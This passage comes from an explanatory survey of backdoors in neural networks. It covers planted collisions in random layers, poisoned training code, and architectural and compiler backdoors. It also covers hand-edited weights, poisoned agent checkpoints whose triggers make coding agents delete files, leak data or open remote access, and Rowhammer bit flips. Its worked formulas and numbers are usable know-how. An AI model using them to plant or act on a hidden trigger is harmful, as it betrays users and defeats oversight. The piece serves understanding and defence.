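Bogdanov and colleagues then give their own construction, which provably gives the holder a very large advantage. It relies on the puzzle of putting a plus or minus sign in front of each of 1,000 random numbers so that the total is as close to zero as possible. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to choose the signs, and some give a total extremely close to zero, but nobody knows how to find one efficiently. It is much easier to choose the signs first and then adjust the numbers to fit.

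In the backdoor, the numbers are a neuron's weights, and the same signs have to work for all m neurons in the first layer. The trainer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a secret z, a list of n signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. For each neuron i, draw a target bᵢ from a normal distribution with variance n, restricted to values between −κ√n and κ√n. Here κ is a tiny number, about 2^(−n/m).
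3. Draw the neuron's weights aᵢ from the usual normal distribution, subject to the condition aᵢ·z = bᵢ.
4. Stack the m lists of weights into a matrix A, use it as the first layer, and train the rest of the network honestly.

A simple way to carry out the third step is to draw honest weights g and shift them slightly:

aᵢ = g + ((bᵢ − g·z)/n) · z

With n = 4, z = (1, −1, 1, 1), g = (0.5, 1.2, −0.3, 0.8) and a target of 0.01, the signed total g·z is −0.2, so each weight has to move by 0.21/4 = 0.0525 in the direction of the matching sign in z. The new weights are (0.5525, 1.1475, −0.2475, 0.8525), and their signed total is 0.01. With 1,000 inputs, the signed total of untampered weights is typically about 32 in size, so each weight shifts by only about 0.03.

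To use the backdoor, the holder replaces x with x + z. The first layer then computes A(x + z) = Ax + Az, which is almost exactly Ax, so the rest of the network receives practically the same numbers as before. Small multiples of z work too. For example, adding 50z changes every entry of the input by 50 but hardly affects the output.

The proof requires three things of the network:

- The first layer must be a random normal matrix that training leaves alone, and it must compress the input, so that m is much smaller than n.
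- The remaining layers together must roughly preserve distances, neither shrinking nor stretching them too much. This rules out ordinary ReLUs but allows "leaky" ones, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. It also means that no later layer may compress.
- The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

The middle condition prevents an outsider from finding collisions in the later layers, so they have to attack the first layer. The restriction to whole numbers is necessary because, with arbitrary real numbers, anyone could find a vector that A maps to exactly zero by solving m equations in n unknowns.

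### How well it hides and how strong it is

The word "statistically" in the paper's title means that this backdoor is fairly well hidden even from an examiner with unlimited computing time, whereas the pancakes are hidden only from efficient examiners. Bogdanov and colleagues measure how well the backdoor is hidden by the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks. This is the largest difference, over all possible tests, between the chance that a test flags a backdoored network and the chance that it flags an honest one. They prove that the distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

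The distance is small because honest matrices already contain such secrets. For a random A, the average number of sign lists z that make every total small enough is 2ⁿqᵐ, where q is the chance that one neuron's total is small enough. If κ is 2·2^(−n/m) and there are 20 neurons, the average is about 11,000. An honest trainer's network then has thousands of backdoors that nobody can find, and the dishonest trainer knows one of them. The two distributions still differ slightly, because the procedure favours matrices with more such lists than average. Most of the proof shows that the number of lists varies little from one matrix to the next.

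For a network with n = 1,000 inputs and m = 20 first-layer neurons, √(m/n) is about 0.14. If that were the exact distance, an examiner shown one network, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, could guess which it was correctly at most 57 percent of the time, even with unlimited time.

That hides the backdoor well by everyday standards, but an examiner's advantage over guessing is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues also give a quick test that gets some way toward the limit by adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights. In the example, the sum for an honest network averages 20,000 with a standard deviation of 200. The backdoor lowers the average by 20 because it removes nearly all the variation along z. An examiner who suspects every network with a sum below 19,990 would be right about 52 percent of the time, so the test is of little use on a single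 network. Over 1,000 networks from the same dishonest trainer, the expected drop in the average sum would be more than three times the standard deviation of that average.

The strength of the backdoor grows like 2^(n/m), which is 2⁵⁰ in the example, or about 10¹⁵. The full bound is less generous. Apart from constants and an arbitrarily small power of m, it is

strength ≥ α^d · 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · γ^(d−1))

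where d is the number of layers, α is the factor that the leaky ReLUs apply to negative numbers, and γ limits how unevenly each later layer stretches different directions. The square root takes the 10¹⁵ down to 8 × 10¹². With α = 0.01, every layer costs another factor of 100, even if γ is a perfect 1. Six layers leave a guaranteed strength of about 8, and with seven the guarantee falls below 1 and becomes empty. A deeper network needs a larger n/m, which also improves the hiding.

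This construction uses lattice assumptions to prove that outsiders cannot find collisions, in honest or backdoored networks, rather than to prove that the backdoor is undetectable, as the pancake construction does. If someone found an efficient way to solve these lattice problems, both proofs would fail, but the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues would stay just as well hidden. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses do not appear to affect the lattice assumptions, since according to the joint statement they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the main ones of which rest on lattice problems.

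### Experiments with clothes and collisions

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothes and shoes. They trained a network to turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar pictures. The frozen first layer compressed the 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings reached about 89 percent accuracy, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models, so the network can still learn something useful under the three conditions. The researchers then added a scaled-up z to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered boot's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. To keep the altered pixels within the permitted range, they had to make all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5 percent.

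The demonstration used a network for which the theorem guarantees very little. With n = 784 and m = 256, 2^(n/m)/√(nm) is about 8/448, far less than 1, and the distance bound is about 0.57, ignoring constants. A trainer can still get very close collisions by choosing a much smaller κ than the theorem allows, but then few honest matrices contain a comparable secret, and an examiner with unlimited time could distinguish a tampered matrix from an honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient examiners still could not, but leave the question open.

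They also tested how well outsiders can find collisions in a single layer with 100 inputs. The table gives the size of Az for the planted secret and for the best alternatives with entries of only −1, 0 and 1 that three methods found. Smaller numbers mean closer collisions.

| Neurons (m) | Planted secret | Changing the single best input | Cool algorithm, best of 100 runs | KernelRound algorithm, best of 100 runs |
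|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted secret is 200 to 400 million times better than anything the outsiders found. But these secrets are far stronger than the theorem's statistical guarantee permits, since its κ would be around 0.001 for m = 10.

Making the secret z stronger by shrinking κ can also expose it. If κ is small enough, z can be recovered with LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short lattice vectors. In tests with up to 50 inputs and n = 10m/3, LLL failed whenever κ was at least 10^(−m/3). With more than 50 inputs, the researchers expect rounding errors to make LLL fail for any κ.

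### What the holder can and cannot do

A collision doesn't let the holder choose the output, so this backdoor is no use for profile cleaning. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use collisions to cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems. A system that uses embeddings to compare faces or search for forbidden pictures would be a more natural target than the bank.

Another reason the theorem doesn't cover the bank's classifier is that the classifier's last layer reduces everything to one decision, and the theorem doesn't allow later layers to compress. This is why the experiments tested embeddings instead of a classifier.

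The collision backdoor also has a legitimate use, which is to let a trainer prove that it made a network. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can check the claim by running the network on 0 and z and comparing the outputs. Under the lattice assumptions, nobody else could have produced such a z. Revealing z gives away the backdoor, but the trainer can instead use a cryptographic proof that shows it knows z without disclosing it.

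Both the cosine backdoor and the collision backdoor depend on a first layer that stays exactly as the trainer drew it, whereas training changes every layer of most neural networks. Even small changes to the first layer can seriously damage either backdoor. Suppose further training moved each first-layer weight by a random amount of about 0.02. For pancakes with 100 inputs and a key of length 20, g·s would shift by about 0.4 of a turn, and on average only 4 percent of the sign reversal would remain. In the collision example with 1,000 inputs, the signed total for each neuron would rise from around 10⁻¹⁴ to about 0.6. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor in random features can survive further training.

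### Backdoors for trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 describe attempts to achieve this kind of hiding in ordinary image classifiers, without a frozen random layer. Both methods change the weights of a trained network, so the adversary needs more than control of the random numbers.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start with a finished classifier and add random noise to the weights of its fully connected layers. For some columns of weights, they also add a random multiple ξ of a secret vector s that has only a few non-zero entries:

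clean reference: w + η

backdoored: w + η + ξ·s

Here w stands for the original weights and η for the noise. Telling the two versions apart is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem that also protects the ReLU backdoor. The proof relies on adding noise to the clean model too, so both versions differ visibly from the original. A bank that had the original weights would notice that someone had changed them, but could not tell whether the change was harmless noise or a backdoor.

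In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) find directions that a network has already learned in its internal features and use them as channels for the backdoor, so an attacker would not have to introduce any foreign structure. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the backdoor withstood several defences that people apply after training. Eggen and colleagues show that detecting it amounts to deciding which of two unknown distributions a network's weights came from. They conjecture that this is intractable in practice, but the backdoor has not been proved undetectable.

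## Changing the training code

Most of the code that trains a model comes from people the trainer has never met. If the bank trained its loan classifier itself, it would probably download an open-source library that dozens of volunteers maintain. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) consider an attacker who is one of those contributors and changes only the code that computes the loss. The attacker knows the kind of task and roughly what the inputs look like, but never sees the bank's applications, the training run or the finished classifier, which is why the attack is called blind.

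### A second loss

In an honest training step, the library computes the loss on a batch and passes it to the part of the program that updates the weights. The altered code does the same, but it also copies the batch in memory, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's label, and computes a second loss on them. For the bank, it might change each requested amount to end in 13 cents and each label to "approve". It then passes on a weighted sum:

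ℓ = α₀ · ℓ_main + α₁ · ℓ_backdoor

The rest of the program receives a single loss value, as usual, and updates the model to lower it. Each update therefore trains the model on both its ordinary task and the attacker's rule.

The training code discards the doctored copies after each step and never changes the stored dataset, so searching the dataset for amounts that end in 13 cents would find nothing.

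Ordinary software tests might also miss the change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three of the most popular PyTorch code collections and found that the tests for the loss checked only that it had the right shape (how its numbers are arranged), not its value.

### Balancing the two losses

If α₁ is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy suffers. A dishonest trainer can try several values, but a blind attacker gets no second attempt. The altered code therefore works out the weights during training, with a method called the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). From the gradients of the two losses, it finds the α₀ and α₁ that minimise

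‖α₀ · g_main + α₁ · g_backdoor‖², with α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither below zero

To see why a short combined gradient is useful, take a model with two weights, where g_main = (3, 1) and g_backdoor = (−1, 1). The gradients have opposite signs for the first weight and the same sign for the second. Weighting them equally gives the combined gradient (1, 1). A small step against it lowers each loss in proportion to the dot product of (1, 1) with that loss's gradient. This is 3 + 1 = 4 for the main task and −1 + 1 = 0 for the backdoor, so the model improves at its ordinary task but learns nothing about the trigger.

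MGDA sets α₀ = 0.25 and α₁ = 0.75, which gives (0, 1). Both products are now 1, so both losses fall. If the shortest combination has length zero, no small step can lower both losses.

Balancing the losses with MGDA helped only modestly. On a task with two backdoors, fixed weights of one third for each loss gave 94.5 percent accuracy on the main task and 93 to 94 percent on the hidden ones. MGDA raised these to 96.0 percent and a little over 95 percent. The paper's text reports a gain of 3 percent or more on the main task, but its table shows 1.6 points. The method's main benefit is that the attacker doesn't have to guess the weights in advance.

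The extra loss also takes time and memory to compute. Both vary so much with hardware and batch size that a trainer would need figures from an untampered run on the same machine to recognize the increase.

### What the hidden rule can be

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted several kinds of behaviour. The table gives accuracy in percent on the ordinary and hidden tasks, without and with the altered code.

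| Ordinary task | Hidden rule | Ordinary accuracy | Hidden accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern means "hen" | 65.3 → 65.3 | 0 → 99 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern means "hen" | 69.1 → 69.1 | 0 → 99 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | Single pixel means "hen" | 69.1 → 68.9 | 0 → 99 |
| ImageNet, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene means "hen" | 69.1 → 68.7 | 0 → 99 |
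| Reading two-digit numbers | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8 → 96.0 | 1 → 95 |
| Counting faces | Identify a person | 87.3 → 86.9 | 4 → 62 |
| Judging film reviews | "Ed Wood" means positive | 91.4 → 91.3 | 53 → 98 |

Even a single pixel was more reliable for an attacker who could change the training code than the large flag pattern was for one who could only select genuine images. For the toy, the altered code simply drew green and yellow rectangles on the training pictures. The researchers then tested the model on photographs they had taken of the real toy in a zoo.

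The number reader shows that a trigger can do more than force a single label. The model normally reads 73 as 73, but one trigger makes it output 10, the sum of the digits, and another makes it output 21, their product. An attacker could make a cheque-reading machine with this backdoor misread the amount at will.

The face counter normally reports how many people are in a photograph, from one to "five or more". When a particular pixel is dark, it switches to identifying people, and the same five outputs stand for four chosen people and "none of them". Someone who could see only the published head counts could then learn who was in the photograph.

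This attack is less blind than the others because the code must identify the people in each training photograph to compute the second loss. It must either read names stored with the pictures or run its own face recogniser. The four people also had more than 90 pictures each in the dataset, and the attack would not recognise anyone who was not in it.

In the film review attack, the code replaced a random part of some training reviews with the name of Ed Wood, a director famous for his bad films, and labelled those reviews positive. The finished model then rated genuine, scathing reviews as positive because they mentioned him, so nobody has to alter an input. Very few reviews in the test set mention him, so the 98 percent presumably comes mostly from reviews into which the researchers had inserted his name. The rule is closer to Goal A than to a backdoor with a key, since it works for any reviewer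 who names Ed Wood. In the bank's case, the equivalent would be a classifier that approves everyone who works for a certain employer.

### Backdoors in the architecture

Training code also defines the model's architecture, meaning its layers and the connections between them. People often copy this definition from a public project, throw away the weights that came with it, along with any backdoor stored in them, and train new ones on their own data. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues put a backdoor in the architecture itself, so that it survives this retraining.

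They added a connection that runs from the input picture straight to a late layer:

layer output = usual output + detector(picture)

The detector uses only fixed operations. One part responds to white pixels and another to black ones, and the detector multiplies the two responses. The product is large only where both colours occur close together, as in a tiny checkerboard. On ordinary pictures it is almost zero, so the model trains normally. When the checkerboard is present, the detector adds numbers large enough to outweigh the rest of the picture.

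Retraining can't remove the detector because it has no weights to retrain. The model's weights could learn to cancel it out, but only if it fired during training and did harm, which almost never happens. On CIFAR-10, a model with the backdoor classified 80.2 percent of clean pictures correctly and 10.0 percent of those with the trigger, the level of random guessing. These figures come from the best of 50 trained models, and an attacker who supplies the model could select it the same way. When the researchers retrained from scratch on photographs of celebrities, a BadNets backdoor disappeared completely, while the architectural one still reduced the model to guessing. In one example, the model labelled every face with the trigger as Will Smith.

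The attacker could not have chosen Will Smith as the trigger's output. Before training, the later layers treat all classes alike, so the class that the large numbers produce depends on trained weights the attacker never sees. In a loan classifier, the trigger might approve everyone who uses it or reject them all, and Snoogle's customers would not pay for a trigger that could get them rejected.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, give the attacker this choice, in models that handle both pictures and text. Their altered architecture changes the internal features φ(x) at one layer to

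φ(x) + T(x) · s

where T(x) is 1 if the text contains a secret word and 0 otherwise. To find s, the attacker runs the model on prompts that involve the desired behaviour and on prompts that don't, and takes the difference between the average features, scaled to the desired strength. The same trick can bias answers to questions about a picture or change what an image generator draws. But s has a meaning only for the weights that produced those features. If somebody retrained the model from scratch, the features would change and s would probably point nowhere useful.

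An altered architecture can also attack other users. Companies that run language models usually process several people's requests together in a batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a few extra operations copy data from one place in the batch to another when a request starts with the trigger. The attacker can then read or replace another user's answer whenever both requests are in the same batch. A less direct version makes the model repeat the other user's question. With the best choice of layer and wording, it succeeded in 93 to 100 percent of tests on three models.

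Küchler and colleagues also built a checker that traces whose data can influence each output. It can prove that an architecture keeps users' data apart for the input sizes examined. Of 1,680 public model files, it proved 361 safe and found 269 that leak by accident, because a compression step measures the range of values across the whole batch. It reached neither result for the remaining 1,050, partly because it needs fixed sizes and a rule for every operation. Such proofs are feasible because an architecture has far fewer operations than a model has weights, and each operation has a known meaning. The proofs rule out leaks between users, but not a trigger that changes only the attacker's own answer.

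### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Before a model runs on a phone or a server, a compiler often translates it into machine instructions for that device. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) altered TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, so that it adds a trigger detector and a switch to any model it translates. The trigger worked every time, and accuracy on clean inputs didn't change. Because the backdoor is added during compilation, inspecting the data, weights or architecture beforehand won't reveal it.

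For text, the trigger used by Clifford and colleagues is a particular spacing of the word "and". There are seven gaps of up to nine words or word pieces each, which gives 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) possible patterns, and the chosen one doesn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia. They call the backdoor "blackbox-undetectable", but they mean this in a weaker sense than the definition of undetectability by Goldwasser and colleagues. An examiner who knew the style of trigger could try all 4.8 million patterns by computer. The image version has 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, which is far too many to try.

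The compiled program contains the backdoor. When the researchers translated one such program back into readable form, they found about 600 extra lines in a section of 12,000, and the whole model had tens of thousands of lines. They consider such a change impractical to find without knowing what to look for. Reading the compiler's source code would expose the backdoor, provided the user can get the source and the compiler they run was built from it. The paper notes that Ken Thompson made this point about ordinary compilers in 1984.

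An attacker can also exploit an unmodified compiler. Computers round after every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, each addition rounds back to 1.00. If the compiler reorders the sum so that the two small numbers are added first, the total is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A ReLU neuron that subtracts 1.00 from this sum then outputs 0 in the original model and 0.01 in the compiled one.

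Compiling a model typically changes the values it computes by about a millionth or less, but Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, used these differences to build a backdoor. They designed a trigger that pushes certain neurons very close to their activation threshold, set the threshold between the original and compiled values, and trained the later layers to respond when those neurons became active. The attacker changes only the model's weights. Across six image classifiers, three compilers and two kinds of hardware, the trigger had no more effect than chance before compilation and succeeded on 96.6 to 100 percent of images afterwards. In one test, they tuned the backdoor to a single combination of compiler and hardware. It worked 99.8 percent of the time on that combination and stayed at chance level on the five others, so an inspector who compiled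 the model with a different compiler would have missed it.

Chen and colleagues also report "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular public models. They found these by searching for inputs on which a model's top two answers nearly tie, so that rounding can change which one the model gives. These weak spots are accidental, and nobody holds a key to them.

In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to seven language models with up to 8 billion weights. The model gives the attacker's answer only if the prompt contains a trigger and the model has been optimised to run faster. The attack's average success rate was 85.1 percent with a standard compiler, 61.7 percent with a technique that records and replays the graphics processor's work, and 95.4 percent when the model's numbers were rounded to eight bits.

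These figures overstate the attack's success because every task offered only two answers. On one medical task, an untouched model already gave the attacker's answer to every triggered question. Comparing the optimised and unoptimised forms of the same model is more informative. Across 14 tests with the standard compiler, the optimised models gave the attacker's answer 86.0 percent of the time, while the unoptimised ones kept the harmless answer 89.5 percent of the time. A little fine-tuning of the later layers on clean data cut the success rate to 2 percent or less, so this backdoor is much more fragile than one built into the architecture or added by a corrupt compiler.

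### Hijacked packages

Attackers have put malicious code into widely used AI software. Clifford and colleagues cite a malicious dependency added to PyTorch when it had more than 15 million downloads a month. In October 2026, attackers compromised version 1.107.0 of LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models. The malware stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI services, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026). This was at least LiteLLM's second such incident, as Briglia and colleagues had already cited one in July. A month later, attackers hijacked Microsoft's Agent Framework package and released two login-stealing versions within about half an hour, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*.

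LiteLLM and Agent Framework are tools for using models, and the malware in both was designed to steal credentials. Neither incident shows that anyone has used a hijacked package to alter a model. In *Position*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) write that attackers have already exploited some of the supply-chain risks around open models. The risks they list include swapping a model for something malicious, which is different from corrupting the code that trains one.

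Still, the step from theft to tampering looks short. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, trace the theft to Python startup hooks, code that runs whenever Python starts. On a computer used for training, a hook like this would run before the training program, even if that program never used LiteLLM. Python also lets one package replace another's functions while a program is running. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, use this kind of weakness in the language to insert innocent-looking code that makes a model less robust. Stolen credentials also allow tampering if they open the account where a company keeps its data or finished models.

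### What access to the code adds

An attacker who controls the training code also controls the data order and the random numbers, because the code loads the data and calls the random number generator. Some attacks on randomness, such as choosing the dropout masks, already require this access. But an attacker who can edit the loss has little reason to manipulate the data order or the random numbers, since they can train the model to follow a rule directly, using a few doctored copies of training examples in memory.

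The blind attacker's main weakness is that they can't check whether the backdoor worked. They may not even know who trained a model with their code. A dishonest trainer such as Snoogle can check, because it trains the model itself.

Altered code is also harder to pass off as an accident than an unlucky shuffle. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov acknowledge that inspection can find their attack, and a loss function that edits its inputs and invents new labels has few innocent explanations. The code also contains the trigger, so a reviewer who finds the backdoor learns how to use it. Inspecting the code can even expose a backdoor in the random initial weights that no efficient test of the weights can detect, because the program that draws the weights has to contain the secret direction or a way of producing it.

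A review helps only if the reviewer reads the code that ran, including the packages it loaded and the compiler that processed the result. A bank that trains its own classifier can keep copies of all of these. If it hires Snoogle to train the classifier instead, the bank sees only the code Snoogle chooses to show, and would have to replay the training run to check whether that code produced the classifier.

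## Changing the finished model

Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who can overwrite that file can plant a backdoor without touching the data, the random numbers or the training code. For the bank, the attacker could be whoever runs the site from which it downloads the loan classifier, or an employee with access to the server that holds it. The attacker can edit the weights directly, train the model a little further on poisoned examples, or flip individual bits while the model is running.

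### Building a path by hand

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) planted backdoors in image classifiers by editing the weights, without any training. Their attacker has the finished model and 50 to 250 pictures of the kind it classifies, but doesn't need the training data.

The method uses neurons the model doesn't need. To find them, the attacker sets each neuron's output to zero in turn and measures accuracy on about 100 pictures. If accuracy doesn't fall, the attacker can repurpose the neuron. Some spare neurons already respond slightly differently when the trigger is present, and the attacker picks the ones with the largest difference.

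Suppose a spare neuron's weighted sum averages 1.0 on clean pictures and 1.5 on pictures with the trigger, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. The two ranges overlap too much to distinguish the pictures reliably. The attacker raises the weights that carry the trigger's signal from the previous layer until the sum averages 2.2 with the trigger and still 1.0 without it, then lowers the neuron's bias, a constant added to the sum, by 1.6. If the neuron is a ReLU, it now outputs zero for nearly every clean picture and about 0.6 when the trigger is present. The attacker repeats this in later layers and gives the last neurons on the path large weights toward the chosen class. With a weight of 20, this neuron would add 12 to that class's score.

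Many image classifiers begin with layers of small filters that scan the picture for patterns. The attacker can replace a spare filter with a copy of the trigger, so that the filter responds strongly wherever the trigger appears. In deeper networks, the attacker instead adjusts the trigger to activate suitable neurons partway through the network.

Every backdoor that Hong and colleagues built had a trigger accuracy of at least 96 percent and lowered clean accuracy by no more than about 3 points. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 kept its 92 percent clean accuracy and had 100 percent trigger accuracy. Editing took a few minutes for small networks and about an hour for a face recogniser.

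Changing the bias also protects the backdoor, because further training on clean pictures can't change the weights of a neuron that is inactive on them. After five more epochs, trigger accuracy was still between 88 and 100 percent. The range for backdoors from poisoned data was 82 to 100 percent, so the advantage is small. Another defence, which removes filters that stay inactive on clean pictures and then retrains the model, weakened the handcrafted backdoors more than the poisoned ones on CIFAR-10.

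Hong and colleagues also evaded a detector that searches for small triggers. It caught only 10 percent of their models once the trigger was larger than 12 by 12 pixels. But the test used 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, so a 12 by 12 trigger covered almost a fifth of each image.

### Seven neurons in an agent

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, applied direct editing to language models that work as agents, running commands on a user's computer. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had found the core idea on its own in February 2026. The attack, called Lazarus, edits a few neurons in the last layer of this type. Each neuron receives a list of numbers h that summarises the text so far, and computes

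a(h) = silu(g·h) · (u·h), where silu(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

The neuron then adds a(h) times a third list, d, to the numbers the model uses to choose its next token. The lists g, u and d are the neuron's weights. If g and u are equal, the neuron's activation is about 100 when g·h is 10 and about 0.005 when g·h is −10, so the neuron has a strong effect in some contexts and almost none in others.

Zeng and colleagues chose neurons whose removal barely changed the model's predictions, and assigned one to each token of the attacker's command. When the text contains the trigger and the earlier tokens of the command, the neuron for the next token activates and pushes the model to produce it. In a model with 8 billion weights, where each neuron has three lists of about 4,000 weights, a seven-token command uses roughly 86,000 weights, or 0.001 percent of the total.

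After an edit to seven neurons, fitted on 23 recorded sessions, an 8-billion-weight model produced the command in 98.8 percent of triggered sessions. After an edit to six neurons, a 27-billion-weight model produced it in 51 percent when the edit was fitted on 23 sessions and 83.7 percent when it was fitted on about 2,400. Neither model produced the command in any test session without the trigger.

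These rates come from recorded sessions in which the researchers supplied the earlier tokens of the command and checked whether the model predicted the next one, so they don't measure how often an agent working freely would carry out the attack. The command also has to match the format the agent's software expects. When Zeng and colleagues tried one edit in a format it had not been fitted to, the success rate was 40 percent.

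Ordinary testing would probably miss the edit. The original 27-billion-weight model completed 41 of 88 tasks on a benchmark for command-line agents, and each of two edited versions completed 37. With one attempt per task, a difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Poisoned checkpoints

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and many users choose a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) that somebody else has modified, for example to improve its coding. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that the high cost of training encourages this sharing, so one compromised model can reach many users. Attackers have already uploaded model files that run malicious code when a program opens them. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the safer file formats and scanners that followed address only code that runs at loading time and can't detect behaviour stored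 in the weights.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of these Microsoft researchers also worked on the experiments in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026), in which the attacker further trains an open-weight model on partly poisoned data and publishes the result as an improved version.

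Syros and colleagues began with about 2,400 sessions in which a larger model had solved coding tasks. They poisoned copies of some sessions by inserting a trigger into text that the agent reads while it works, followed by a harmful command. Depending on the version, the command deleted the user's files, leaked the user's commands or opened the computer to outside control. They paired each poisoned session with a matching clean one so that the model would learn to respond to the trigger and not to the surrounding text. A short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks then repaired some of the damage to the model's general ability.

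The attack needed more poisoned sessions to work in unfamiliar software projects than on tasks resembling the training data. With 600 poisoned sessions, it succeeded at least 86 percent of the time on tasks resembling the training data, but 33 to 63 percent of the time in unfamiliar projects, depending on the model and the command. In unfamiliar projects, it never succeeded with 240 or fewer sessions, and it succeeded 84 to 95 percent of the time with 1,200. The 1,200 sessions are close to the threshold of about 1,000 that Pallakonda and colleagues found for their agent backdoor. But Syros and colleagues kept the clean data fixed, so the number of poisoned sessions and their share of the data rose together, and we can't tell from the results which one mattered.

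The table gives average scores in percent on two coding benchmarks, and the success rate of the attack with 1,200 poisoned sessions.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | Original | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| | After poisoned training | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2 |
| 9 billion weights | Original | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
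| | After poisoned training | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1 |
| | After reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8 |

Syros and colleagues write that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost ability. That is fair for the smaller model, but the larger one stayed seven points below the original on SWE-bench Verified, mainly because more of its attempts ran out of time. The smaller model scored higher than the original on TerminalBench-Lite, partly because the original received no extra reinforcement learning. A user who compared only the published scores might still prefer the backdoored version.

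The clean reinforcement learning left the backdoor almost unchanged. Earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, cited in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, also found that backdoors in language models survived standard safety training.

The attack has a conspicuous weakness, which is that anyone who read a poisoned model's reasoning would have a good chance of noticing it. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned sessions included reasoning that openly acknowledged the trigger. When the researchers left that reasoning out of the sessions, success in unfamiliar projects fell from 95 to 1 percent for the smaller model and from 84 to 0 percent for the larger.

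*Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that a researcher planted a backdoor of this type in an open-weight model for less than $100. Under specific conditions, the backdoor could run code remotely or steal confidential data. The price is believable. Syros and colleagues did their poisoned training on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor that rents for around $2 an hour, so $100 buys about 50 hours. Their reinforcement learning used four processors, which would cost more.

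### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker who can run a program on the same machine as a model may be able to change its weights without write access to the file. The computer holds the weights in memory while the model runs. On some memory chips, a program that repeatedly reads the same rows can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer.

Flipping one bit can change a weight a great deal. A standard 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign, a power of two and a fraction. The weight 0.05 is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, and the computer stores the power −5 as 122, or 01111010 in binary. If the third bit from the right flips, 122 becomes 126, which stands for 2⁻¹, and the weight becomes 0.8. If the leftmost bit flips, the weight becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁷, which would wreck the model.

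In *TBT* (2020), Rakin, He and Fan used such flips to plant a backdoor. They changed 84 of the 88 million bits in a ResNet-18, which then put 92 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger into their chosen class. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025) reduced the number of flips to one. The attacker flips a bit to enlarge a single weight between a neuron near the end of the network and the chosen class, then designs a trigger that gives that neuron a large output. If the flip raises the weight from 0.05 to 0.8, an ordinary picture that gives the neuron an output of 0.5 adds 0.4 to the class's score instead of 0.025. A trigger that raises the output to 20 adds 16 instead of 1.

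The attacker still has to flip the right bit, and which bits will flip depends on the individual chip. The method is therefore poorly suited to backdoors that require many precise changes, such as the Lazarus edit, which alters 86,000 weights. Hong and colleagues add that Rakin's method creates weights so large that someone who looked at the weight distribution could notice them.

### A backdoor locked with a signature

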